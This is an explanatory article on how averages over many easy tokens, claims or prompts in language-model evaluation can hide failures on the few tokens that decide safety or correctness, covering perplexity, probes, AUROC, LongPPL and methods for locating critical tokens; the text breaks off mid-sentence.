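# How averages over easy tokens hide failures on the tokens that decide safety

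## How language model outputs are scored, from tokens to safety results

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are neural networks that predict text. Safety researchers want to know whether a model refuses to help build a bomb, lies to its users, or gives sound medical advice. They usually score what the model writes, or what happens inside it as it writes, and report a single number. In most cases that number is an average over many small units, such as the words of a reply, the statements in an answer, or the questions in a test. Most of those units are easy to get right, so the average can look good even when the model gets the few that matter wrong.

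### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Most English tokens are whole words, but words in other languages are more often split. In their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "So long and thanks for", the model in the textbook's example gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33. To produce text, a program picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end, and runs the model again on the longer text. A 300-token reply therefore takes 300 picks, each of which depends on all the earlier ones. The probability of the token at position $i$, given everything before it, is usually written $p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$.

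The *per-token loss* measures how badly the model predicted one token. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next:

$$\ell_i = -\log p(w_i \mid w_{<i})$$

If the next word was "all", to which the model gave a probability of 0.44, the loss is 0.82 (using natural logarithms, as throughout). A token at probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6, and a token the model was certain of has a loss of zero. The loss uses logarithms because the probability of a whole text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes too small for a computer to store. The logarithms of those probabilities can be added instead.

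Longer texts are always less probable, so a fair comparison has to correct for length. *Perplexity* does this by taking the mean loss over the $N$ tokens of a text and then undoing the logarithm:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. The textbook's chapter on simple word-counting models, *n gram language models*, uses a toy language of three colours and the test text "red red red red blue". Model A gives every colour a probability of one third, and its perplexity is 3. Model B gives red 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each, and its perplexity is 1.89. B scores better overall, but it gives the single blue token a probability of 0.1, compared with 0.33 for A, so A would be the better choice if blue mattered most.

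Perplexity also depends on which tokens enter the average. The same chapter leaves out the marker that opens a sentence, because it follows the end of the previous sentence with a probability of almost 1 and counting it would make the score misleadingly good. *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for Hugging Face's software library, shows how to exclude any chosen token from the mean by giving it a special label. According to the same page, the way a model splits text into tokens also directly affects its perplexity. *n gram language models* explains that better perplexity usually goes along with better performance on real tasks but does not guarantee it, so the improvement needs to be checked on the task itself.

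Loss and perplexity compare a model with a text. To compare two models with each other, or one model before and after further training, researchers often use the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). It measures how far one distribution over next tokens, $Q$, lies from another, $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{w} P(w)\,\log\frac{P(w)}{Q(w)}$$

Suppose only two next tokens are possible. If $P$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1 and $Q$ gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.37. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ gives 0.51, so the order matters. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions agree exactly. Each position in a text has its own divergence, and the value for a whole reply is again typically a sum or mean over positions.

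### Activations, probes and reward models

The measures so far use only the model's output probabilities. Other methods use its *activations*, the long list of numbers that represents each token inside the network. Each layer updates this list, and the network mixes in information from earlier tokens.

A *probe* is a small classifier that takes activations as its input and estimates whether some property, such as deception, is present. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio put the idea forward in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) as a way to study what the middle layers of a network do. A common form is logistic regression, which serves as the baseline in *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026), a paper on detecting deception:

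$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid h) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $w$ is a list of weights of the same length, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Real activations contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* uses a hypothetical network of three neurons. Its average activation on the subject of cats is (0.8, 0, 0.35), which defines a "cat" direction. Using those numbers as the weights and $b = -0.5$, an activation of (1, 0, 1) gets a probability of 0.66 and an activation of (0, 1, 0) gets 0.38.

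Such a probe produces one score per token, but its user generally wants one score per text. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, describe two more choices that determine how token scores become a text score. The *detection mask* is the set of tokens that the probe may use. In one of their examples, the instructions to the model contain the word "honest" or "deceptive", which would give the answer away, so the mask excludes the instructions and covers 7 of the 56 tokens. *Pooling* is the rule that combines the scores of the tokens in the mask. It can take the mean, the maximum or the last token's score, or it can use weights learned from data. For token scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the mean is 0.3, the maximum is 0.9 and the last token's score is 0.1.

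A *reward model* judges a whole reply. It takes a prompt and a reply and returns one number, and developers use that number to train other models toward replies that score well. The training data consist of pairs: for each prompt there is one reply that a person (or another AI) chose and one that they rejected. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual recipe, which turns the two scores into a probability that the first reply is the preferred one:

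$$P(\text{chosen beats rejected}) = \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the probability that the chosen answer is preferred is 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 give the same probability, because only the difference counts. Training pushes this probability up across all the pairs. "Chosen" only means "better than the other one". Jurafsky and Martin show a pair about whether ketchup is a smoothie in which the chosen answer is false.

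The most common kind of reward model computes its score from the activation at the last token of the reply, without explicit averaging. Lambert also describes a less common kind, the outcome reward model, which produces a score at every token and is trained to predict whether the final answer is correct. One version averages the token scores before converting them into a probability for the whole reply.

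### Error rates and AUROC

A probe or any other detector returns a score, and someone has to choose the threshold at which a score raises an alarm. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless cases that the detector flags, and the *false negative rate* is the share of harmful cases that it misses. Suppose a detector flags 50 of 1,000 harmless conversations and 80 of 100 harmful ones. Its false positive rate is 5% and its false negative rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also raises more false alarms. These can be a serious burden when harm is rare, since a 5% false positive rate produces 50,000 alarms per million harmless conversations.

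Researchers can compare detectors without fixing a threshold by reporting the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of harmful cases caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful cases score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful case scores higher in three of the four pairings, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

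As Bajwa and Poesio note, the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not their size. That makes it convenient for comparing probes whose scores lie on different scales. It also means that a high AUROC does not by itself provide a usable threshold. Because the area covers every threshold, it includes performance at false positive rates that no operator would accept. A detector can therefore have a respectable AUROC and still miss most harmful cases at the strict threshold where it would have to run.

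### Three levels of averaging

Researchers average safety results at three levels, the lowest being the tokens in a reply. For example, a deception probe might score each of the 200 tokens in a chatbot's answer, with the mean used as the answer's deception score. Mean per-token loss is also an average over tokens.

Above the token level, the scored units are the claims in an answer or the criteria on a grader's checklist. A long answer about a disease may contain 20 *atomic claims*, short statements that each carry one piece of information and can be checked alone. If 19 are correct, the answer scores 95%, whether the wrong claim is about the year a doctor first described the disease or the drug a patient must avoid.

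The highest level is the prompts in a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. The standard score is the percentage of questions the model gets right, as Jurafsky and Martin describe for tests of knowledge and reasoning. If a model refuses 990 of the 1,000 harmful requests in a safety benchmark, its refusal rate is 99%. That rate is the same whether the ten requests it answered asked for rude jokes or for instructions for making nerve gas.

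A single published number can involve more than one level of aggregation. For a typical probe result, researchers average scores over the tokens in each conversation, then compute an AUROC across all the conversations, so a detail can be lost in the averaging before the AUROC is computed.

### Two replies that differ in one word

Patients with rheumatoid arthritis take the drug methotrexate once a week. If a patient asks a chatbot how to take it, two possible replies of about a hundred tokens each could differ by a single word, with "Take 15 mg once a week" in the first and "Take 15 mg once a day" in the second. The first reply describes normal treatment, but a patient who follows the second may die.

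A pharmacist comparing the two would look at one word, which gets only about a hundredth of the weight in a mean over tokens. The central questions are how well such averages can reflect a difference in one or a few units, and what researchers can do when they can't.

The problem does not arise in tests where the tester knows where the answer will be. For example, Jurafsky and Martin test how a model classifies sentiment by having it continue the text "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The test uses only that position. In an ordinary reply, somebody has to find the deciding position first, and researchers disagree about how to recognise one.

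The tokens that decide safety are not necessarily the ones that are hard to predict. Tokens do differ greatly in how predictable they are. In the 1940s Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had people guess a hidden text letter by letter. In the example that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, the guesser goes wrong mostly at the beginnings of words and in places where many continuations are possible. A token is *easy* for a particular model in a particular text when the model gives it a high probability, so that its loss is low.

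Deciding whether a token is *shared*, by contrast, requires comparing two cases. A shared token is the same, or nearly as likely, in the good reply and the bad one, so it carries little information about which reply it came from. One measure of this is the logarithm of the ratio between the token's probabilities in the two cases, which is close to zero for a shared token.

The methotrexate replies show that a token's loss does not determine whether it is shared. Suppose both replies recommend keeping the tablets in a "cupboard". Many other words would have fitted ("drawer", "cabinet", "box"), so the model might give this one a probability of only 0.05, for a loss of 3.0. The token is hard to predict, but it is shared because it is just as likely in the safe reply as in the dangerous one. The word "day" is different. Most tablets are for daily use, and a model that has the dosing wrong might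 give "day" a probability of 0.97, for a loss of 0.03, making it one of the easiest tokens in the reply. A model that has the dosing right might give it 0.02. The logarithm of the ratio is then 3.9, far from zero, so the token is not shared. A search for high-loss tokens in the dangerous reply would find "cupboard" and miss "day".

A word that appears in both replies can still have different activations in each. The advice about the cupboard follows the dose, so the model processes it with either "week" or "day" already in the text, and the activations at "cupboard" may differ depending on which word it was. A probe could in principle detect that difference.

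## What an average over tokens can and cannot show

The two methotrexate replies differ in about one token in a hundred, and simple arithmetic gives the effect of that token on an average. A token is *decision-critical* if its value settles, or reveals, whether the output is safe, honest or correct. If $f$ is the fraction of critical tokens in a text, the mean loss is a weighted sum of two means:

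$$\bar{\ell} = (1-f)\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{easy}} + f\,\bar{\ell}_{\text{crit}}$$

If two models do equally well on the easy tokens but their mean losses on the critical ones differ by $d$, their overall means differ by only $f \cdot d$, where $f$ is the fraction of tokens that are critical. This shrinking is called *dilution*. When a single token decides whether a reply is safe, a reply ten times as long dilutes that token's loss ten times as much.

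### Two tokens in a hundred

Two hypothetical models, A and B, are scored on a text of 100 tokens. On 98 of them, both models have a loss of 0.05, which means they give the right token a probability of about 0.95. On the other two, A gives the right token a probability of 0.9 and B gives it 0.1.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on each easy token | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Loss on each critical token | 0.11 | 2.30 |
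| Mean loss | 0.051 | 0.095 |
| Perplexity | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Chance of getting both critical tokens right | 81% | 1% |

Here $d$ is 2.2 and $f$ is 0.02, so the means differ by 0.044. Model A is 81 times as likely to get both critical tokens right, but a reader who saw only the perplexities would probably call the models similar.

B can even have a slightly lower perplexity than A. If its loss on each easy token were 0.001 instead of 0.05, its perplexity would be 1.048, compared with A's 1.052, but it would still get both critical tokens right only 1% of the time.

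An average over all tokens retains some information about the critical ones. The total losses of A and B in the table are 5.1 and 9.5, and the difference of 4.4 is the logarithm of 81. If we knew that the losses on the other 98 tokens were identical, we could recover the whole gap by multiplying the difference in means by 100. In practice those losses also differ between models, for reasons unrelated to the decision. Suppose these differences vary independently from token to token, with standard deviation $s$. A mean over all $n$ tokens then has a signal of $fd$ and noise of $s/\sqrt{n}$. If we know which tokens are critical, we can average over them alone, which gives a signal of $d$ and noise of $s/\sqrt{fn}$. This improves the signal-to-noise ratio by a factor of $1/\sqrt{f}$, or about 7 when $f$ is 0.02, even though it uses fewer tokens. The same arithmetic applies to a mean of a probe's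 token scores.

### A measured case: long documents

The clearest measurement of dilution comes from research on how well models use long documents, not on how safely they behave. Developers often cited low perplexity on long texts as evidence that a model could handle 32,000 tokens or more, but such models could still do badly on tasks that required them to use those texts. *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) traced this mismatch to averaging over all tokens.

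Fang and colleagues began with LongEval, a test in which the model reads a long list of lines, each with its own name and number, and then must state the number for one name. Most of the expected reply repeats words from the question, and only the number depends on the list. They gave two models lists of different lengths and computed perplexity separately for the number and for the rest of the reply.

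| | Accuracy | Perplexity, answer tokens | Perplexity, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B, 2,000-token prompt | 100% | 1.49 | 2.15 |
| Yi-6B, 28,000-token prompt | 48% | 2.08 | 2.24 |
| CLEX-7B, 2,000-token prompt | 82% | 1.31 | 2.22 |
| CLEX-7B, 28,000-token prompt | 24% | 2.59 | 2.24 |

Both models failed more often as the list grew. Perplexity on the answer tokens rose with the failures, while perplexity on the other tokens hardly moved. CLEX-7B's accuracy also dipped oddly to 34% at 3,000 tokens, then recovered to 84% at 4,000. Between those two lengths, its perplexity fell from 2.33 to 1.23 on the answer tokens and from 2.31 to 2.17 on the other tokens.

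With short lists, both models predicted the answer better than the words around it, so those words were not especially easy. They were uninformative because their loss was nearly the same whether the model succeeded or failed, which makes them shared tokens here.

Ordinary documents have no marked answers, so Fang and colleagues needed another way to find the tokens that depend on distant text. They had a model predict each token twice, once from the whole preceding text $l_i$ and once from only the last $K$ tokens, $s_i$. The *long-short difference* is the gain from the longer text:

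$$\mathrm{LSD}(x_i) = \log P(x_i \mid l_i) - \log P(x_i \mid s_i)$$

Suppose a report names a town on page 2 and again on page 40. A model given the whole report might assign the second mention a probability of 0.6, and the same model given only page 40 might assign it 0.03. The difference in log probability is then 3.0 nats.

On LongEval, most answer tokens had a difference above 2, so the long text made them at least 7.4 times as likely. Most other tokens were below 0.5. The difference alone identified answer tokens with 85.6% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The confusing cases were tokens that the long text made more likely but still improbable. A second filter removes these by requiring $\log P(x_i \mid l_i)$ to exceed a threshold, which was −2 in the main experiments (a probability of about 0.14). Together the two filters reached 98.2% accuracy. In GovReport, a collection of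 long government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had a difference above 2.

*LongPPL* is the tested model's perplexity on only the tokens that pass both filters. A strong model chooses these "key tokens". Fang and colleagues computed LongPPL for nine models on 50 government reports and compared the results with the models' scores on three long-context benchmarks. Lower perplexity is better, so a good measure should have a correlation with benchmark scores close to −1.

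| | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| All tokens, weighted by gain from long text | −0.43 | −0.21 | −0.17 |
| LongPPL | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

Nine models is a small sample, but the 95% intervals for the two correlations do not overlap, so LongPPL's advantage on LongBench is probably real. By the usual approximation, the interval runs from about −0.99 to −0.82 for the correlation of −0.96, and from about −0.72 to 0.60 for the correlation of −0.11.

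Dilution may not be the only reason plain perplexity did so badly. Models that cut text into longer tokens have more to predict at each step, so their perplexity per token tends to be higher. The four models with the highest plain perplexity (Phi-3-small, Qwen1.5-14B, Yi-6B and Qwen2-7B) are also the four with the largest vocabularies. The LongEval experiment is better evidence for dilution, because it compares each model only with itself.

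LongPPL's results also depend heavily on how the key tokens are chosen. Without the second filter, LongPPL hardly correlated with the benchmarks. When each model chose its own key tokens, eight of the nine scores fell between 1.64 and 1.75, and the measure no longer separated good models from bad. This is probably because the filters keep tokens that the choosing model predicts well from the long text, so a weak model that chooses its own tokens is scored mainly on its successes. The choosing model need not be very large, though. Llama-3.1-8B gave correlations of −0.96, −0.89 and −0.90.

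### Training on the key tokens

Standard training minimises the plain mean loss, so dilution affects what a model learns as well as how it scores. Fang and colleagues proposed a weighted alternative, *LongCE*:

$$\mathrm{LongCE} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min\!\left(\frac{P(x_i \mid l_i)}{P(x_i \mid s_i)},\, \gamma\right) \log P(x_i \mid l_i)$$

The weight is close to 1 for any token that the long text does not help to predict, whether easy or hard. It rises for tokens that the long text does help to predict, up to a cap of $\gamma = 5$. The town in the earlier example would have a ratio of 20, so it would get the maximum weight. Unlike in LongPPL, the model being trained computes the weights itself.

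After 100 training steps on books, Llama-2-7B scored 24% on LongEval with standard training and 46% with LongCE. LongCE also raised the RULER score from 38.6 to 48.3, but it raised the score on LongBench, which contains more realistic tasks, only from 26.6 to 27.2. When the training texts were scientific papers, the gain on LongEval was at most two points for Llama-2-7B, but it was 4 to 6 points for the larger Llama-2-13B and 10 to 16 points for Mistral-7B. Average scores on six short-text benchmarks were the same for both methods.

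LongCE requires extra computation, so 200 steps took 12.5 hours instead of 7. When trained on the books, the model still did better with LongCE for the same training time. A hundred LongCE steps, which take a little over six hours, gave 46% on LongEval, whereas 200 standard steps gave 24%.

### Evidence against LongPPL

Later results suggest that LongPPL does not carry over well to other problems. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, trained Gemma-3 4B on school maths problems with solutions in 14 styles, from a bare answer to long explanations with repeated checking. They tested which property of the solutions best predicted the trained model's accuracy. Plain perplexity, measured before training, had a rank correlation of 0.82 with accuracy, where a positive value means lower perplexity went with higher accuracy. LongPPL reached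 only 0.60 with $K = 64$ and 0.62 with $K = 256$. Their own measure, the smallest number of trainable parameters needed to reach a set accuracy, reached 0.93.

Prasad and colleagues suggest that the solutions were too short for a long-context correction to help. That can only be part of the explanation, since eight of the 14 styles average more than 256 tokens. Another likely reason is that a step in a maths solution often depends on the line just above it, which the long-short difference does not measure. LongPPL is also meant for comparing models on the same text, whereas Prasad and colleagues compared texts for the same model. Their result is good evidence against using LongPPL as a general replacement for perplexity, but it provides little evidence about long documents.

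The same experiments seem to include a case of dilution. In three of the styles, the solution began with two, four or eight irrelevant steps taken from other problems. As the number of irrelevant steps rose, accuracy fell from 26.3% to 21.4% and then 11.7%, but perplexity improved from 3.43 to 3.12 and then 2.86. Each irrelevant step ends with the same short statement that it was wrong, which a model soon learns to predict, so the added text probably brought the average down.

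Plain perplexity did even worse on puzzles such as rotating a coloured cube or counting rectangles, where it ranked four solution styles in exactly the wrong order. Bare answers had the highest perplexity (15.4) but gave the best accuracy, while full explanations had the lowest perplexity (1.6) and gave the worst. A bare answer averaged 7 tokens and an explanation 183, so the answer itself had far less weight in the explanation's average. Four styles are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is consistent with dilution.

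In *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used LongPPL to compare small models with different ways of looking back over earlier text. Documents with fewer than ten key tokens often gave unstable estimates, some of them extremely large, so they dropped 1,102 of their 10,000 documents. The rest had an average of 78 key tokens out of about 13,300, or 0.6%. If a document has five key tokens and the loss on one of them rises by 10, LongPPL becomes 7.4 times as large. With 78 key tokens, the same change raises it by only 14%. Restricting the average to key tokens stops easy tokens from diluting failures, but it also makes the score depend heavily on a few predictions.

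In other respects, Qiao and colleagues' results support LongPPL. One change to a 217-million-parameter model left its ordinary loss nearly the same, while its LongPPL improved substantially and its RULER score rose from 35.3 to 44.8. But they measured the ordinary loss on short texts of about 500 tokens, so part of the contrast comes from the choice of texts, not the averaging.

It is also unclear whether key tokens are a distinct group. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?*, tested three models on six books, repeatedly doubling the amount of earlier text available. Each doubling made between 40% and 55% of tokens easier to predict and between 35% and 46% harder. Long context therefore helps a large share of tokens at least slightly. Fang and colleagues' figure of under 10% counts only the tokens it helps a great deal, so the share depends on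 the threshold chosen.

Hu and colleagues also noticed that the models became more confident as the text grew longer, even where their top prediction was wrong, and suggest that this explains part of the fall in perplexity. If so, the average can improve without the models making better use of the distant text.

### When a few tokens dominate the mean

A mean can dilute the tokens that decide safety, but it can also give a few tokens too much influence. A token's loss has no upper limit, and a token to which the model assigns a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. In a text of 100 tokens where the other 99 each have a loss of 0.05, that token contributes almost three times as much as the rest combined. If it is only an unusual name, the mean makes the model look much worse than it is.

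In *When Mean CE Fails*, Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) studied this problem by comparing the mean cross-entropy (CE) loss with the *median*, the value that half of the token losses fall below. They also tracked the 95th percentile, the value that 95% of them fall below, to examine the worst predictions.

In one experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, was taught 120 invented facts and tested on 1,200 questions with new wording. Between the fourth and twelfth pass through the training data, the mean loss on the correct answers rose by 60%, from 0.216 to 0.346, but accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 84.8%. The median loss kept falling, from 0.0009 to 0.0001, while the 95th percentile rose from 1.01 to 1.49. The worst losses came mostly from fill-in-the-blank questions, where the model tended to produce a question mark instead of the missing name, although it could answer questions about the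 same facts in other forms.

Over the 12 passes, the failure rate had a correlation of 0.84 with the median and only 0.27 with the mean. The median would still have been the wrong guide for choosing which version of the model to keep. The mean was lowest after the fourth pass, when accuracy was highest, while the median was lowest after the twelfth, when accuracy had dropped by three points. The median was so close to zero that it could show almost no change.

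The other experiment provides stronger evidence. It used *distillation*, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a "teacher". Guo and colleagues trained a teacher on simple children's stories, and then trained four students of the same size. At each position, one student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every token, and the others learned from only the teacher's 40, 15 or 5 most likely tokens. Claude Sonnet 4 graded 200 story continuations from each model on a scale of 1 to 5.

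| | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all candidates | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

The top-5 student has the worst mean loss but the best grade. It learned nothing from the teacher about less likely words, so it gives many of them tiny probabilities, and its loss is very high when a real story uses one. Its loss is above 10 on 2.9% of tokens, compared with 0.4% for the teacher, and these tokens contribute at least 0.29 to its mean of 1.708. When the student writes its own stories, it can avoid those words.

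The differences in grade are small, and all the models wrote rather poor stories. The top-5 student's lead over the student trained on all candidates is statistically significant, but its lead over the teacher is not. The pattern across saved versions of the models is more convincing. Among 15 versions of the teacher and its students, the grade had a correlation of −0.94 with the median loss and −0.22 with the mean. Among 18 versions of models trained without distillation, which differed only in size, learning rate and length of training, both correlations were −0.98. The median therefore tracked the grade better than the mean only when the training method changed the shape of the loss distribution.

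### Concordance, and what it misses

Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and the 95th percentile alongside the mean, and checking whether the three agree. They measure agreement by *concordance*. For a set $S$ of summary statistics and a collection of models, this is

$$\pi(S) = \frac{\text{number of model pairs on which all statistics in } S \text{ agree about the order}}{\text{number of model pairs}}$$

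Suppose three models have mean losses of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and median losses of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7. Ranking by mean and ranking by median put the first two models in opposite orders but give the same order for the other two pairs, so the concordance is 2/3.

The concordance of the mean and median was 0.96 for the models trained without distillation and 0.51 for the teacher and its students, which is about what two unrelated rankings would give. In the fact-learning experiment it was 0.18, so the two statistics usually disagreed about which model was better. A low value is an easily computed sign that the choice of statistic will affect which model looks best, but it does not show which statistic to trust, as the fact-learning experiment illustrates. Guo and colleagues themselves recommend the mean when the goal is to match the full distribution of text or to get the probabilities of rare words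 right.

High concordance doesn't rule out a failure, because all the statistics can miss it. In the table comparing models A and B, the median and 95th percentile are 0.05 for both models. Only a more extreme statistic, such as the 99th percentile, would separate them. In the variant where B is slightly better on the easy tokens, the mean, median and 95th percentile all favour B, so the concordance is 1, even though B is the model that almost always gets a critical token wrong. Because the median ignores extremes, a few irrelevant ones don't distort it, but it also misses a failure on two tokens in a hundred.

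### The direction of the error

Whether a mean ranks two models correctly on the critical tokens depends on how much they differ elsewhere. If one model is worse by $d$ on the critical tokens, it still gets the better mean whenever its advantage on each of the other tokens exceeds

$$\frac{f}{1-f}\,d$$

In the government reports that Qiao and colleagues used, $f$ was about 0.006. An advantage of 0.006 per token on the rest of the text would therefore cancel a disadvantage of 1 on every key token. A difference in style or confidence could easily produce an advantage that large.

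A mean loss is too favourable when the critical tokens are rare, the losses on them are moderate, and the model does well on everything else. Many safety failures probably fit this description, since a dangerous reply can be fluent and almost entirely correct. Padding the text with predictable words lowers the mean further. Measuring the loss on the model's own reply instead of a correct one can hide the failure completely, as with the word "day" in the dangerous methotrexate reply.

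The mean can also make a model look worse than it is. This happens when a few tokens have enormous losses but do not matter for the task, as with the question marks in the fact-learning experiment. Developers may then reject a better model.

A plain mean works well when the differences between models shift the loss on most tokens in the same direction, as with the story models that differed only in size and training. It is also the right choice when the aim is to predict the whole text, because every token then counts.

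## What makes a token decision-critical

To average over only the decision-critical tokens, we first have to find them. Researchers have proposed several tests, which often pick different tokens. This is partly because "critical" can mean that a token causes an outcome or that it merely reveals one.

### Causing and revealing

Suppose a patient asks whether it is safe to double a dose. The chatbot begins with "Yes", gives reasons for 150 words, and closes with "so doubling it is fine". If it had begun with "No", it would have given different reasons and a different conclusion, so "Yes" caused the outcome. The closing words are a sign of the outcome, because they are common in dangerous replies and rare in safe ones. But they did little to cause it, since almost any ending would have recommended doubling the dose after 150 words in favour of it.

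A token causes an outcome to the extent that replacing it and letting the model continue changes how often the outcome occurs. It reveals the outcome to the extent that the token's probability differs between good and bad replies. A monitor can detect dangerous replies using tokens that only reveal the outcome, but repairing a reply, or training the model not to produce it, requires finding the tokens that cause the outcome.

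### Five tests

The simplest way to identify a decision-critical token is to label it, either by hand or through the design of the task. In LongEval, for example, Fang and colleagues knew in advance that the number was the answer. Labeling takes almost no work when the task fixes the token's position, but in free text someone has to read every reply. It also assumes that readers can see where a reply went wrong, but a visible mistake may appear later than its cause.

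Another method compares two models on the same preceding text and looks for tokens on which they disagree. Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, applied it to wrong solutions of maths problems. They trained one copy of a model on correct solutions and another on incorrect ones, and then scored each token $y_t$ of a wrong solution:

$$\log s_t = (1+\beta)\log P^{+}(y_t) - \beta \log P^{-}(y_t) - \log Z$$

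Here $P^{+}$ and $P^{-}$ are the probabilities from the "correct" and "incorrect" models, $\beta$ controls how much the difference between them counts, and $Z$ rescales the result. A low score marks a suspect token. With $\beta = 1$ and $Z$ ignored, the word "day" in the methotrexate reply scores −7.8, because its probability is 0.02 under the "correct" model and 0.97 under the "incorrect" one. "Cupboard", at 0.05 under both, scores −3.0. However, a word with a probability of 0.0005 under both models scores −7.6, so the formula also flags words that are merely rare.

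On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, this comparison took as little as 0.002% of the computation that resampling needs. It works only if the two models differ in the relevant way. If both have the dosing wrong, they agree on "day" and the comparison misses that token.

A context test, such as the long-short difference, removes some of the earlier text and checks whether the prediction changes. Computing plain perplexity for Mistral-7B took Fang and colleagues 2.8 seconds per document. LongPPL took 11.3 seconds when an 8-billion-parameter model chose the key tokens and 56.4 seconds when a 72-billion-parameter model did.

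This test works only if the deciding information is in the text the tester removes. It also favours certain kinds of words. Hu and colleagues found that nouns and adjectives gained most from additional context, and that the first token of a word usually gained more than the rest. Tokens also tended to gain more when they completed a phrase that recurred in the added text. Many such tokens are probably names, and a reply can get the names right but still reach the wrong conclusion.

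The cheapest automatic test looks for positions where the model is uncertain, as measured by the *entropy* of its next-token distribution:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Entropy is zero when the model puts all its probability on one word and 3.0 when it spreads it equally over 20 words. The model computes these probabilities anyway, so the test takes little extra computation. It works only if entropy is high at the decision-critical tokens.

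Resampling is the most direct test of cause. The tester generates $N$ new continuations from just before a token and $N$ from just after it, and compares how often they succeed. If $\hat p_t$ is the share of continuations that reach the right answer when the model starts after token $t$, the effect of the token is the drop

$$\Delta_t = \hat p_{t-1} - \hat p_t$$

A language model's continuation depends only on the text so far, so a token has the same effect whether the model chose it or someone inserted it. The drop is therefore a causal effect of the token, apart from sampling error. The test requires an outcome that a program can check and a model that sometimes succeeds. It also takes a lot of compute, because sampling $N$ continuations at every position of a $T$-token solution means generating about $NT^2/2$ tokens. For a 300-token solution with 64 continuations per position, that is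 about 2.9 million tokens.

*Substitution* is a variant that forces the model to use a different token. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) starts with correct solutions and replaces each token with the model's next most probable alternatives. The model then completes each solution by always taking the most probable token. A token counts as critical if every reasonable alternative leads to a wrong answer. Substitution and resampling can give different results when the model is confident, because resampling from just before a token usually produces the same token again.

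### Critical tokens and the point of no return

Lin and colleagues used resampling to find the point where a wrong solution can no longer be corrected. They took 100 wrong solutions to GSM8K problems and 100 to problems from the harder MATH dataset, and generated 64 continuations after every token. Their *critical token* is the first token after which no continuation reaches the correct answer and fewer than 5% do from any later position. In one solution the critical token was "owed", and a correct answer became much more likely when the model wrote "paid" instead.

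Lin and colleagues found a critical token in 199 of the 200 solutions. This is not surprising, because a solution rarely succeeds after stating a wrong final answer, so almost every wrong solution must contain a critical token. More informatively, when they made the model choose a different token at that position, about 30% of single attempts succeeded, and more than 90% of the problems had at least one success in 64 attempts.

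The critical token differed from the token that human annotators had marked as the error in 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions. It came before the marked error 56 times and after it 31 times in MATH, and 33 times before and 32 times after in GSM8K. When the critical token came first, the solution was practically lost before the visible mistake appeared, whereas when it came later, the model could still have corrected the mistake.

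The definition does not require a large drop in the success rate. The rate just before a critical token may have been only one in 64, so some critical tokens remove a chance that was already tiny. The zero is also an estimate, since a position with a true success rate of 2% gives no successes in 64 attempts about 27% of the time.

### Cliff tokens and the start of failure

*Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) looks for the point where a solution starts to fail. One of its problems requires finding the distinct prime divisors of 1,092, which is 2 × 2 × 3 × 7 × 13. Llama-3.1-8B wrote a 7 where the 3 belongs and gave their sum as 22 instead of 25. The solution could still succeed before that 7, but most continuations after it failed.

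They define a *cliff token* as one at which the success rate drops by more than an adjustable threshold:

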